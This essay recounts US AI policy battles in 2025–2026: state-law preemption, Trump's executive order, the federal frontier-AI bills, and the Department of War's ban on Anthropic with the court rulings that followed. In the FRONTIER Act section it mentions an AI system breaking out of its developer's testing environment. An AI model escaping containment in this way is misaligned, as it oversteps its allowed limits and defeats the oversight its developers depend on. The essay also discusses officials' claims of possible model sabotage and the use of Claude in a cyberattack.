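On 13 November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that hackers had used Claude that September to attack about 30 organisations, including government agencies in several countries. It thought the Chinese state had very probably sponsored the hackers. The company called the campaign the first documented large-scale cyberattack "executed without substantial human intervention", as Common Dreams quoted it.

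Chris Murphy, a Democratic senator from Connecticut, called on X for tougher AI regulation. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, replied that Murphy was being "played by people who want regulatory capture", The Stack reported. LeCun believes companies like Anthropic use questionable studies to scare politicians into passing rules that would disadvantage open models, which anyone can download and run, according to The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture*.

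Rules could well have that effect. A company that runs its model on its own servers can watch for misuse and cut off an attacker, but the maker of an open model loses that control once people download it. A law requiring every developer to monitor its users would make strong open models hard to release legally, and companies like Anthropic would lose some of their cheapest competition. LeCun also had an interest, because Meta had built much of its AI strategy on open models.

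Others also distrusted Anthropic's report. Security specialists complained that it contained no "indicators of compromise", the technical traces that let other organisations check their own networks for the same intruders. One consultant rated the report "90% Flex 10% Value". These criticisms are a good reason not to base a law on that report alone, but they do not show that the attack was invented or that Anthropic disclosed it to get a law passed.

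LeCun accused a senator of being fooled, which is closer to the meaning of regulatory capture than Sacks's accusation that a company was scheming. A company cannot capture the rules without an official who goes along with it. But LeCun's reply was not evidence of why Murphy held his view, and Murphy thought the industry had captured the other side. Less than two weeks later, Murphy said that "the AI industry controls this White House", as Weigel (2025) reported in *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*.

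Murphy's post does not seem to have changed any votes. He and every other Democrat had already voted in July to delete the moratorium, so he was mostly rallying people who agreed with him. Two other senators, Democrat Maggie Hassan and Republican Joni Ernst, raised the same attack in a letter to the national cyber director on 2 December. Hassan and Ernst (2025) were careful to attribute the claims to Anthropic, and urged his office to keep working with Congress and other agencies. No evidence connects their letter to Murphy's post.

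### Preemption returns

On 18 November, five days after Anthropic's disclosure, Trump used Truth Social to call for "one Federal Standard" and complain that state overregulation threatened the AI investment boom. Axios' *Trump backs ban on state AI laws* (2025) reported that Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, was trying to add preemption of state AI laws to the must-pass annual defence bill. The White House was also circulating a draft executive order that would fight those laws by filing lawsuits and withholding federal funds.

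DeSantis objected on X the same day. Fox News reported that he called preemption a "subsidy to Big Tech" that would stop states from protecting people against, among other things, online censorship of political speech. Greene posted again that week that states "must retain the right to regulate and make laws on AI". Her opinion was well known by then and she was leaving Congress, so this post threatened the leadership much less than her June post had.

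Republicans in Congress persuaded Trump to hold back the draft order while they looked for a bill that could carry preemption, according to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*. They did not find one, and in early December Scalise conceded that the defence bill was not the "best place" for preemption. Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* credits the defeat to a coalition that included child-safety groups, the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon, AI safety advocates and Bernie Sanders. DeSantis and Greene gave the coalition two more prominent Republicans to quote. But the same alliance had won in July, before DeSantis's posts appeared, and it might well have won again without them.

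### The case against a patchwork

Trump went back to the executive order. On Monday 8 December, he wrote in a Truth Social post quoted by WUSF (2025) that "There must be only One Rulebook" if America was to keep its lead in AI. The same day, Sacks gave the fullest version of the administration's case in a long X post, *ONE RULEBOOK FOR AI*.

Sacks first argued that a company may develop a model in one state, train it in a second, run it in a third and serve customers in all fifty. He called this "clearly interstate commerce", which he said the framers of the Constitution had meant the federal government to regulate. He counted more than 1,200 AI bills in the states and over 100 enacted measures, figures that Webull carried in a syndicated story. LexisNexis (2025) cites a National Conference of State Legislatures count showing that 40 states enacted AI laws in 2025 alone.

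The argument could hold even if each of these laws were good on its own. On the All-In podcast that autumn, Sacks said SB 53 was not a bad bill by itself and that the problem came when each state had its own version, MeriTalk reported. His remark at least partly supports Mowshowitz's claim that Sacks had spoken well of the law shortly before he attacked Anthropic. If every state passed a sensible law on reporting AI incidents, each with its own definition of an incident, deadline and form, the fiftieth law would probably add very little safety. Developers would still have to pay lawyers to read it, and start-ups would feel that cost most.

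Another objection is that when California's rules shape a model sold everywhere, Texans use a product shaped by legislators they cannot vote out. The administration objected most strongly to state rules that might affect what a model tells its users. Sacks pointed to laws in Colorado and California and said the states' "regulatory frenzy" encouraged "woke AI".

The last part of the case is about China. Trump wrote that America was beating every other country but would not stay ahead for long if fifty states, "many of them bad actors", had a say in rules and approvals. A Chinese developer deals with one national government. If an American company has to wait for several state regulators before it can release a model, the whole country loses part of its lead. The state that caused the delay bears only a small share of that loss, so its legislators have little reason to consider the effect on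 the country.

People well outside the White House accept much of the argument for uniform federal AI rules. When the Democratic congressman Scott Peters backed a federal AI bill in July 2026, he praised it for setting uniform standards "instead of a fifty-state patchwork".

Some of the supporting evidence is weaker than the argument. Sacks counted AI bills, but fewer than one in ten had become law, if his round numbers are about right, and the count presumably includes the child-safety measures he promised to leave alone. It therefore does not measure how many state laws a developer must obey when training a model.

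The constitutional argument has a bigger gap, because the commerce clause gives Congress the power over interstate trade. If Congress has not acted, a challenger must rely on a narrower doctrine called the dormant commerce clause, which mainly stops states from favouring their own businesses over out-of-state ones. In its analysis of the draft order, the Institute for Law & AI gave the example of a law that put heavy duties on out-of-state developers and exempted local ones. It expected the best-known state laws on frontier safety to survive such challenges. Sacks had made a good case for an act of Congress, but the president was about to sign an executive order.

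### DeSantis, Sacks and the December order

DeSantis made this objection on X the same Monday. Raw Story's *National GOP reamed by Ron DeSantis over AI oversight* quotes him as writing that an executive order "doesn't/can't preempt state legislative action". He allowed that Congress could preempt the states in theory, but said it had offered no coherent rules and "just wanted to block states from doing anything for 10 years". He called that "an AI amnesty" and doubted that Congress had the votes because the idea was so unpopular.

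Sacks's post opened by denying that the plan was an "AI amnesty" or an "AI moratorium". He argued that the dispute was about jurisdiction, meaning who should write the rules. MRC Free Speech America (2025), an advocacy group, presented the post as an answer to worried state politicians such as DeSantis. Sacks also promised that preemption would not apply to state child-safety laws or force communities to host unwanted data centres.

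DeSantis was right about the law and about the record up to that day. The moratorium would have removed state rules and put nothing in their place, and Sacks was defending a federal standard that nobody had yet written. DeSantis's point about public opinion is harder to judge. In a November poll for the public relations firm Edelman, only 17 per cent of Americans wanted greater use of AI in everyday life. But people can dislike AI and still prefer one set of rules for it.

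DeSantis had already objected to preemption three weeks before his post, and the week before it he had proposed an "Artificial Intelligence Bill of Rights" for Florida. Among other things, the plan would stop utilities from charging customers extra to support data centres, according to Washington Examiner's *DeSantis rolls out AI regulation proposal as Trump warns states to defer*. The audience he cared about most was probably in Tallahassee, where the Florida House was holding a week of committee hearings on AI. The Republican speaker, Danny Perez, had planned the hearings to study the technology's effects on different industries, but DeSantis's fight with Trump came to dominate them, according to Florida Phoenix's *'AI Week' crashed by Trump-DeSantis battle over regulation* (2025).

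Trump signed the order on 11 December. He gave Attorney General Pam Bondi 30 days to create an AI Litigation Task Force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws. Lutnick was to identify laws that require AI models "to alter their truthful outputs", and Sacks and Kratsios were to recommend the text of a federal statute. ASIS International's *Trump Signs AI EO* lists further measures. States that enact or enforce certain AI laws can lose broadband funding, much the same threat that backfired on Cruz in June. The order also started work at the Federal Communications Commission on a possible national disclosure standard for AI models, and at the Federal Trade Commission on how the law against deceptive practices applies to them.

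The order includes the exceptions Sacks had promised for state laws on child safety, data centre infrastructure and the state's own purchases of AI. But the exceptions apply only to the statute that he and Kratsios were to recommend, so they would not stop Bondi's task force from suing over state laws in those areas.

Orlando Weekly noted that DeSantis had emphasised all three subjects, and his posts may have helped win the exceptions. But at least one exception, for children's online safety, was already under discussion before he objected. Cruz and Blackburn had agreed to it in June, and Trump had promised to protect children in his post of 18 November.

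After the signing, DeSantis said at Florida Atlantic University that the state could keep regulating AI: "We have a right to do this". Utah's Republican governor, Spencer Cox, had called for an alternative that would protect both children and American competitiveness. Bannon told Axios that Sacks was "completely" misleading the president on preemption (*States defiant in face of Trump's AI executive order*, 2025). Blaming Sacks let Bannon attack the policy without attacking Trump. Amodei had similarly treated his quarrel with the White House as a disagreement with one adviser.

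*Trump's AI executive order advances corruption, not innovation* (2025), a release from the office of California's Democratic governor, Gavin Newsom, accused Trump and Sacks of "running a con" to enrich themselves and their associates. There is some evidence that the industry shaped the order. The Revolving Door Project cites a Bloomberg report that Andreessen Horowitz, a large investor in AI companies, influenced its contents. But lobbying of this kind is common and legal, and it falls well short of showing that the order was a con.

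On 17 December, Democratic Senator Markey introduced the States' Right to Regulate AI Act, which would bar the administration from spending federal money to carry out Trump's AI order, according to Axios' *Senate Dems fight back on Trump's AI order* (2025). The bill could have stopped the order if it had passed, but Republicans controlled both chambers.

The Florida House then sided with the White House, and DeSantis's AI bill failed, according to the Washington Examiner's *DeSantis lambastes White House over possibility of blocking state-level AI laws* (2026). Trump's order had no power to stop Florida from passing the bill, but his opposition gave Republican legislators a reason to oppose it.

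### The federal bills of 2026

In March 2026 the White House published the framework Sacks had promised, and Blackburn released a draft called the Trump America AI Act. Although she had sunk the moratorium, her draft would override at least some state AI laws, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. The draft also contained federal protections for children online and for copyright, whose absence had been a large part of her quarrel with Cruz. Sacks told Bloomberg Television that Congress could pass a bipartisan bill within months and that the reception on Capitol Hill had been "very good", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Trump Tech Adviser Sees Path to AI Bill That Even Democrats Like* (2026).

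Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan wrote a draft bill that came out of the House in June. Their Great American AI Act would have blocked state laws on the development of AI models for three years and put federal duties on large frontier developers, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). It would have displaced, among other laws, a California requirement to publish summaries of training data.

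Critics came from both directions. Chip Roy, a very conservative Texas congressman, called preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) considered the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety so far, but thought that as written, its sweeping preemption would make it do more harm than good. DeSantis was still talking about an "amnesty for Big Tech" that month, this time in response to reports that the White House and its allies in Congress might attach preemption to another bill.

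On 23 July Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act. It would require the largest developers to publish risk frameworks, submit to independent audits and report serious incidents. It would preempt state rules on transparency, auditing and the reporting of catastrophic risk, a narrower set than the draft covered. In a statement included in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Representative Jay Obernolte's office, one of the Republican sponsors, Erin Houchin of Indiana, pointed to an AI system that had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week. The bill differs considerably from the 2025 moratorium, which offered the states nothing in exchange for their powers.

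By September Cruz had moved even further and was negotiating with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, and John Thune, the Republican majority leader, over a Senate bill that would require frontier developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that the draft would also override state AI laws and that the senators disagreed about who should run the safety tests. Cruz wrote on X that he was working with Klobuchar and Thune on catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats. His post confirmed the talks and showed other Republicans that the Senate's main champion of the moratorium now accepted some federal safety rules.

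Bullock traces the wider change in Washington to April 2026, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model and the model's unprecedented cyber capabilities. The announcement gave Republicans who had feared overregulation a national security reason to want some federal rules. If he is right, Mythos did more to change the terms of preemption than any post by Greene, DeSantis or Murphy.

It did not produce a law. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that people following the Senate bill saw it as the only option with a chance before 2027. Less than three weeks later the talks had stalled, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Cruz said he was frustrated and that his committee could now take up a bill only in the "lame duck", the weeks between the November election and the new Congress.

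Democrats won both chambers of Congress in that election and will take control in January 2027. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026) expect the patchwork of state laws to remain, though they think the new Congress could pass a federal standard.

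## February 2026: the posts that announced a ban on Anthropic

Preemption needed an act of Congress, but the Department of War could use its position as a customer to pressure an AI company. In early 2026 it demanded new contract terms from Anthropic. The two sides negotiated mostly by email until late February, when officials began attacking the company and its chief executive on X. On 27 February Trump and Hegseth each announced a ban on Anthropic in a social media post, four days before Hegseth signed any formal designation.

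### The demand for "any lawful use"

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Anthropic's model Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Department of War had Claude Gov, a version for national security work whose terms were looser than the commercial version's and let users analyse foreign intelligence and run offensive cyber operations. But Anthropic's terms always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to the undisputed facts in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. While those limits were in force, the department gave the company a Top Secret clearance and the $200 million agreement that Amodei cited against Sacks in October.

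That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a platform meant to give the department's three million military and civilian staff access to AI models. The department asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Hegseth made this a rule for all suppliers in his AI strategy memo for the Department of War (2026), telling officials to put standard "any lawful use" language into every AI contract within 180 days. He wanted models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". His main reason was speed. He called military AI a race and wrote that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", in which a model does not do quite what its users intend.

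Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but not the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Amodei explained why in emails to Emil Michael, who negotiated for the department, and then publicly on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). In the statement, he objected to mass surveillance because he thought the law had fallen behind the technology, so a promise to obey the law would not be enough to prevent it. He wrote that the government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI can combine those scattered records into a full picture of anyone's life.

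His objection to fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human, was mostly about reliability. He thought such weapons might one day become critical to national defence, but today's models were not reliable enough to run them. He had offered to work with the department on improving them, but wrote that it had not accepted.

Amodei and Hegseth met on Tuesday 24 February. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said many other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until late Friday afternoon to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from other agencies and the department's partners. He said he might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to force the company to supply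 Claude without restrictions.

Amodei called these threats "inherently contradictory" because one implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the other that it was essential to it. The threats make some sense as bargaining tactics, since either would hurt Anthropic, but the department can't have believed both things about Claude. Hegseth had also set a deadline more than four months earlier than the one in his memo.

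### The posts before the deadline

On Thursday 26 February the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, wrote on X that the department's request to Anthropic was simple and common-sense, and that the department would not let any company "dictate the terms regarding how we make operational decisions" (Salcedo, 2026, *Pentagon's Anthropic Request Is Simple, Common-Sense*). He also denied that the department wanted to do either of the things Anthropic had refused to allow, writing that mass surveillance of Americans was illegal and that the military did not want autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement" (OPB, 2026, *Anthropic refuses to bend to Pentagon on AI safeguards*).

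The dispute may have come down to definitions. Parnell was ruling out illegal surveillance, but Amodei was worried about surveillance that the law still allows. A drone that a soldier launches but that picks its own targets has some "human involvement", yet Anthropic would probably still have called it fully autonomous. Nolan (2026), in *The Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO a 'liar' with a 'God complex'*, also thought definitions might explain the dispute. An Anthropic spokesperson told her that the department's latest contract language had made "virtually no progress" and included legalese that would let the department disregard the safeguards at will.

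Michael was much angrier than Parnell. He posted about Anthropic six times in about two hours between late Thursday and early Friday, according to The Daily Beast's *Rattled Pentagon Goon Melts Down on X After Snub by AI Company*, a hostile article that quotes most of the posts in full. In the first he called Amodei "a liar" with a "God-complex" who wanted to control the US military personally. In another he wrote that Anthropic had dropped its own safety policy but "thinks they should dictate ours". That week the company had in fact given up a 2023 promise never to train a model unless it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate. Michael had found a real inconsistency, but it has little bearing on whether Claude can safely choose military targets.

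Democratic senator Elissa Slotkin asked on X why Hegseth would not promise never to use AI for mass surveillance of Americans. Michael replied that the department had said exactly that, and that Amodei was trying to "re-write your laws by contract". He later called Claude's "constitution", the document that sets out the values Anthropic trains the model to follow, a plan to impose corporate laws on Americans.

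In his most substantial post, he wrote that American troops should not have to call Amodei for permission to shoot down a swarm of enemy drones, and he added the hashtag #CallDario. The complaint had some basis, since Michael later told the court that Anthropic's leaders had said at a December meeting that the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of the limits. But Anthropic was offering a way to relax its limits in particular cases, and it said it had also proposed contract language that disclaimed any say over military operations.

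Michael's private dealings with Amodei remained "cordial and amicable", according to Anthropic's head of policy, though anyone following the dispute only on X would have thought the talks had collapsed. Michael did not dispute that account in court. The posts did not isolate Anthropic within the industry. By Friday morning, more than 330 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had signed a letter supporting it, Nolan reported.

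### The two posts of 27 February

Trump posted first, on Truth Social at 3:47 p.m. on Friday, more than an hour before the deadline. He called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" that had tried to "STRONG-ARM" the Department of War into obeying the company's terms of service instead of the Constitution. He ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately and said the government would not do business with the company again. Agencies such as the Department of War would have six months to phase the technology out. He threatened to use "the Full Power of the Presidency" to make the company comply if it did not help during that time, with "major civil and criminal consequences".

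Hegseth's post on X followed a little over an hour later. He accused Anthropic of "arrogance and betrayal" and of cloaking itself in the "sanctimonious rhetoric" of effective altruism, and wrote that its true objective was "to seize veto power" over military operations. He then directed his department to designate the company a supply chain risk, and wrote that, "effective immediately", no contractor, supplier or partner of the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". He called the decision final. Anthropic itself would keep serving the department for up to six months to allow a move to "a better and more patriotic service".

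The same day, Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* that neither the department nor the White House had contacted it directly about the state of the talks. It promised to challenge any designation in court. It told customers that Hegseth had no legal authority for the wider ban and that only work on Department of War contracts could be affected.

Many people mistook Hegseth's order to designate the company for the designation itself. Bloomberg's *Pentagon Casts Cloud of Doubt Over Anthropic's AI Business* (2026) reported that night that the Pentagon had "declared" Anthropic a supply chain risk. Hegseth did not sign the written determination that the law requires until 3 March, the day after Michael finished the memo justifying it.

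### What the formal designation covered

Hegseth made the designation under section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code, which protects only national security systems from sabotage by an "adversary". Congress wrote the law in 2010, when it was worried about the global supply chain for information technology. *Pentagon's Anthropic Designation Won't Survive First Contact with Legal System* (Endrias and Rozenshtein, 2026) found only one earlier public case under this law or a related procurement law, against a Swiss cybersecurity firm with reported Russian ties.

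Anthropic received Hegseth's letter on 4 March. It was much narrower than his post.

| | Trump's post, 27 February | Hegseth's post, 27 February | Designation, 3 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who had to act | Every federal agency | Every contractor, supplier and partner of the military | The Department of War and contractors on its national security systems |
| What they had to stop | All use of Anthropic's technology | "Any commercial activity" with Anthropic | Buying Anthropic's products for those systems, directly or through a subcontractor |
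| Time allowed | Six months for some agencies, none for others | None for contractors, up to six months for the department | None |
| Law cited | None | None | Section 3252 |

A company might sell weapons software to the military and also use Claude to answer questions from its civilian customers. The letter would require it to keep Claude out of the weapons software, but the post would require it to stop working for the military or else give up Claude altogether and sell nothing to Anthropic. Endrias and Rozenshtein pointed out that Amazon and Google are major military contractors and also provide Anthropic's cloud computing, so Anthropic could not have operated if they had obeyed the post literally.

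Section 3252 is much narrower than that. Just Security's *What Hegseth's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation of Anthropic Does and Doesn't Mean* explains that the section covers systems used for purposes such as intelligence, command and weapons, but not routine ones such as payroll and logistics. Lawmakers passed a separate law when they wanted the government to stop dealing with any company that used certain Chinese telecommunications equipment.

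In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) told customers on 5 March that the letter did not affect the vast majority of them. Michael described the ban in similar terms that week on Sacks's podcast, All-In. According to Semafor, he said that he did not want Lockheed Martin designing weapons with Claude, but that if Boeing wanted to use it to build commercial jets, "have at it". Hegseth's post prohibited that kind of commercial use, and he had not withdrawn it. A government lawyer later conceded that this part of the post had no legal effect.

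On 5 March the department's chief information officer went further than the letter and ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products from all department systems within 180 days, including those that section 3252 does not cover. Hegseth had sent Anthropic a second letter under the related procurement law, and the company challenged that letter in a separate case.

The talks had continued. On the morning of 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." The same day, the technology news site The Information published a memo that Amodei had written to his staff on 27 February. In it, he accused OpenAI and the department of "straight up lies" about their own new agreement. Amodei apologised for the memo's tone the next day and mentioned "productive conversations" with the department. Michael then posted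 on X that there was no active negotiation, Fortune (2026) reported.

Semafor's sources said the leaked memo had encouraged the administration to go through with the designation. The dates don't fit this account well, because Hegseth had already signed. The leak more plausibly helped end the talks.

### What the agencies did

Civilian agencies acted on Trump's post without waiting for anything more formal, and the later designation did not apply to them. On 27 February the General Services Administration suspended all Anthropic models on USAi, its AI platform for the government. The Office of Personnel Management blocked access to Claude. The director of the Federal Housing Finance Agency announced on X that his agency was ending all use of Anthropic's products. An internal State Department message told staff "to cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP" and cited the president as the reason.

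The next day the Nuclear Regulatory Commission turned down a request to use Claude. On Monday 2 March Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reposted Trump's message on X and wrote that his department was also dropping Anthropic. The National Nuclear Security Administration sent the company stop-work orders. By the time Hegseth signed the designation on Tuesday, the Department of Veterans Affairs had suspended Claude.

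No one could name an agency that acted on Sacks's posts in October, but this time the agencies' own messages cite the president, which is strong evidence that his post caused the cut-offs. The agencies would very likely have obeyed a signed order too, so his position as president probably mattered more than the platform. But a signed order would normally have gone through lawyers, who might have asked what authority he had. Endrias and Rozenshtein found no statute authorizing the government-wide ban, and warned that agencies ending contracts because of it would be acting on "a presidential social media post".

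The military was slower than the civilian agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Endrias and Rozenshtein cite a *Wall Street Journal* report that American forces used it in strikes on Iran hours after Trump announced the ban. *A Timeline of the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute* (Hendrix, 2026) lists a *Washington Post* report from 4 March that they were still using Claude in the war. Trump and Hegseth had both allowed for a six-month transition, so this use did not violate their orders, but it suggests that commanders were not very afraid of sabotage.

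### Contractors, customers and revenue

Private companies had to guess how far the ban reached. Major law firms advised government contractors to check where they used Anthropic's products and prepare alternatives, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026). Trade associations did not know whether the department would reject products already on sale that contained code written by Claude. Small developers had the same worry about open source libraries, because they often can't tell who or what wrote each line.

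More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts about working with it. Three government contractors ended their contracts, or the government told them to, and three deals totaling over $180 million fell through just before closing. Other customers asked for shorter contracts or the right to leave at any time. One partner switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, a civilian agency. Anthropic reported these losses when it sued on 9 March, five days after Hegseth's letter arrived, so the posts may not have caused all of them.

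Anthropic's executives also told the court that they expected an immediate loss of more than $150 million in annual revenue from existing and anticipated Department of War contracts, according to The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*. They said more than $500 million in expected public sector revenue could shrink or disappear if defence contractors left. Krishna Rao, the chief financial officer, said the company could lose from hundreds of millions to several billion dollars in 2026, depending on how broadly customers interpreted the government's actions.

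Anthropic could have survived losing the department as a customer, since its revenue had been running at $7 billion a year the previous October. The largest losses in Rao's range would have come from private companies that took the phrase "any commercial activity" in Hegseth's post literally, or that didn't want trouble with the Pentagon. Hegseth's letter was narrower than his post, but the post mattered more to these companies.

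Anthropic made these forecasts as a litigant and had a strong incentive to make the danger sound serious. A federal judge blocked most of the measures on 26 March, before anyone could see whether the worst forecasts would come true.

### The department's argument

Officials mainly argued that a private supplier should not decide how the military uses its tools. Lazarus (2026) reported in *Emil Michael, the Silicon Valley exec turned Trump official* that Michael took this view on X and in the press. Hegseth wrote that the president and the American people should determine the future of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". Voters can remove a president and Congress can tighten the surveillance laws, but neither can remove Amodei. If he thinks the government should not buy Americans' location records, he can try to persuade Congress. If he instead wrote a stricter rule into a contract,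 he would get his way without persuading anyone outside the negotiations. A supplier with very different politics could use the same method to obstruct a war that Congress had authorised.

In practice, words such as "mass" and "autonomous" need interpreting, and a commander under attack can't wait for lawyers to do it. The more military software relies on Claude, the more operations a single disagreement with Anthropic could hold up. Endrias and Rozenshtein considered the designation unlawful, but they agreed that a vendor with the power to restrict uses during military operations creates "a single point of failure". OpenAI and xAI had already accepted the department's terms, signing contracts that allowed all lawful uses. Within hours of Hegseth's post, OpenAI announced a further agreement for classified work. OpenAI said this agreement included limits much like Anthropic's, though these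 may add little to existing law.

In his memo of 2 March, Michael argued that Anthropic had become a danger as well as an unsuitable supplier. He described Claude as a "black box" controlled by "a hostile party", which might disable the model or change its behaviour during an operation. As evidence of hostility, he cited the company's public criticism of the department and an Anthropic executive's question about the use of Claude in a military operation. In court on 24 March, the government's lawyer, Eric Hamilton, asked what would happen if Anthropic installed a "kill switch", according to Courthouse News' *Feds say Hegseth tweet about Anthropic was not a final agency action*. He said the department needed "total trust" in such a partner, and that Congress had created the designation so that officials could remove a risky supplier without having to deal with each contract separately.

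The argument about who should decide is a good reason for the department to stop buying Claude, but not to stop Boeing from using it on commercial jets. Anthropic never denied that the department could stop buying Claude, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch to another supplier. The wider ban depended on the claim about sabotage, for which the department had little evidence. Anthropic told the court that it cannot reach, alter or switch off a model once the department has installed it, and that the department tests each new model before using it. Michael did not dispute this. Anthropic could still tamper with a model before delivery, and testing might miss it, because nobody fully understands how these models work. But the government eventually conceded that Claude is no riskier in this respect than any other company's model.

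## How the court treated the posts against Anthropic

Anthropic sued on 9 March 2026. On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California blocked the measures against the company with a preliminary injunction, a temporary ban that a judge grants when the party asking for it will probably win and would otherwise suffer lasting harm. On 27 August, Lin gave Anthropic final judgment on most of its claims without a trial, because the two sides disputed few of the facts.

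Everyone in the case, including Anthropic, agreed that the Department of War could stop using Claude and buy from a company that accepted its terms. The dispute was about three further government actions: Trump's ban on all federal use, Hegseth's order to military contractors, and the formal designation of 3 March. Trump and Hegseth had issued the first two as social media posts, so Lin had to decide the legal status of such posts.

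### The hearing on 24 March

At the hearing on the injunction, Lin asked the government's lawyer, Eric Hamilton, about the sentence in Hegseth's post that barred military contractors from "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Hamilton agreed that he knew of no statute that let Hegseth give such an order, and that the sentence had "absolutely no legal effect at all". He also agreed that it did not describe what the department meant to do, since the department had no plan to drop contractors for unrelated dealings with Anthropic. When Lin asked why Hegseth had made the statement, Hamilton said he didn't know.

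The concession was tactically useful because a court would have nothing to block if the sentence had no effect. But Hamilton would not agree to an injunction against the sentence, because the department was "continuing to assess the situation" and would act "as needed". Lin concluded that the government was keeping the threat in reserve, and she blocked it.

Hegseth never withdrew the post. At the next major hearing in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*, on 30 July, another government lawyer, James Harlow, described the contractor ban as no longer part of the case, according to Parloff's (2026) live notes. Anthropic's lawyer, Michael Mongan, answered that anyone could still read the post on X. Harlow then suggested that Lin could send the matter back to Hegseth if she wanted him to clarify whether the ban existed, which contractors had been wondering for five months.

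### When a post counts as a government decision

The Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make decisions, generally lets a company challenge only a "final agency action". Under the Supreme Court's test in *Bennett v. Spear* (1997), an action is final if it completes the agency's decision-making and has legal consequences. The government argued that Hegseth's post failed this test because only the later designation had legal consequences.

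In March Lin relied mostly on the wording of Hegseth's post, which said that the contractor ban took effect immediately and that his decision was final. She took him at his word. In August she gave fuller reasons. Hegseth was the head of the department, not a junior official whose opinion a superior might revise, and he had demanded immediate compliance. The department also has wide freedom to choose its contractors, so it could enforce the ban quietly, without any statute, by giving the next contract to someone else.

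Lin cited a 2003 case in which the federal appeals court in Washington treated a press release as a binding rule. In the release, the Environmental Protection Agency had announced that it would not consider certain pesticide studies on human subjects. Courts can review a decision that people have to obey even if the government announces it informally.

Finally, the government argued that Hegseth could not have meant what he wrote, since he plainly had no power to order it. Lin thought this reasoning would defeat the purpose of the law, and she was surely right. If courts could review only actions an agency had authority to take, an agency could escape review by exceeding its powers. Once she found the ban reviewable, Anthropic won the point automatically, because the government had already conceded that no statute supported the ban.

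She was less sure about the part of the post where Hegseth directed his department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. She called it "a close call" whether this was a final decision or only an instruction to start the paperwork, and she left the question open because she found the designation unlawful either way. Her ruling therefore does not let companies challenge every announcement on X. If an official merely posted that an agency would look into a company, for example, the post would probably fail both parts of the test.

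Trump was not a defendant, so Lin addressed his post by reviewing the actions agencies took to carry it out. The agencies argued that dropping Claude was "internal IT housekeeping", but their own messages cited the president's order, which made this hard to believe. Lin found that the Department of War and eight civilian agencies had issued unlawful orders to stop using Anthropic's products.

### The elements of a retaliation claim

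First Amendment retaliation occurs when the government unlawfully punishes a person or company for protected speech. In the Ninth Circuit, the group of federal courts that includes California's, a plaintiff must show that its speech was protected, that the government's response would discourage a person of ordinary firmness from saying such things again, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. If the plaintiff shows all three, the government can still win by proving that it would have done the same thing without the speech.

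The government argued that Anthropic had only bargained hard over a contract and had not engaged in speech. Lin answered that Anthropic had also made its case to the public. In January Amodei had published a long essay that called for "bright red lines" on AI surveillance and autonomous weapons. He gave *The New York Times* an interview on the subject on 12 February and issued a company statement two weeks later. Lin considered the limits on the government's use of AI a matter of great public concern, and the law gives speech on such matters its strongest protection.

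The government did not dispute that its actions would discourage others from speaking. Trade associations told the court that their members feared similar treatment, and 38 people who work in AI warned that professionals would stop openly debating the technology's risks.

Most of the argument was about motive. In March the government pointed out that none of this would have happened if Anthropic had agreed to its terms. Lin replied that the right comparison was with a company that refused the same terms but kept quiet about it, and that the government would normally respond to such a company by finding another supplier.

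By August the government was arguing that it would have considered Anthropic the same risk even if the company had stayed silent. But Anthropic's two limits had applied for as long as the department had used Claude Gov, and nobody there had called them a security risk until newspapers reported the dispute. The government had also begun to argue that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model regardless of what its contract allowed. That is hard to reconcile with the government's position in March that Anthropic's signature would have been enough.

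### The officials' words as evidence

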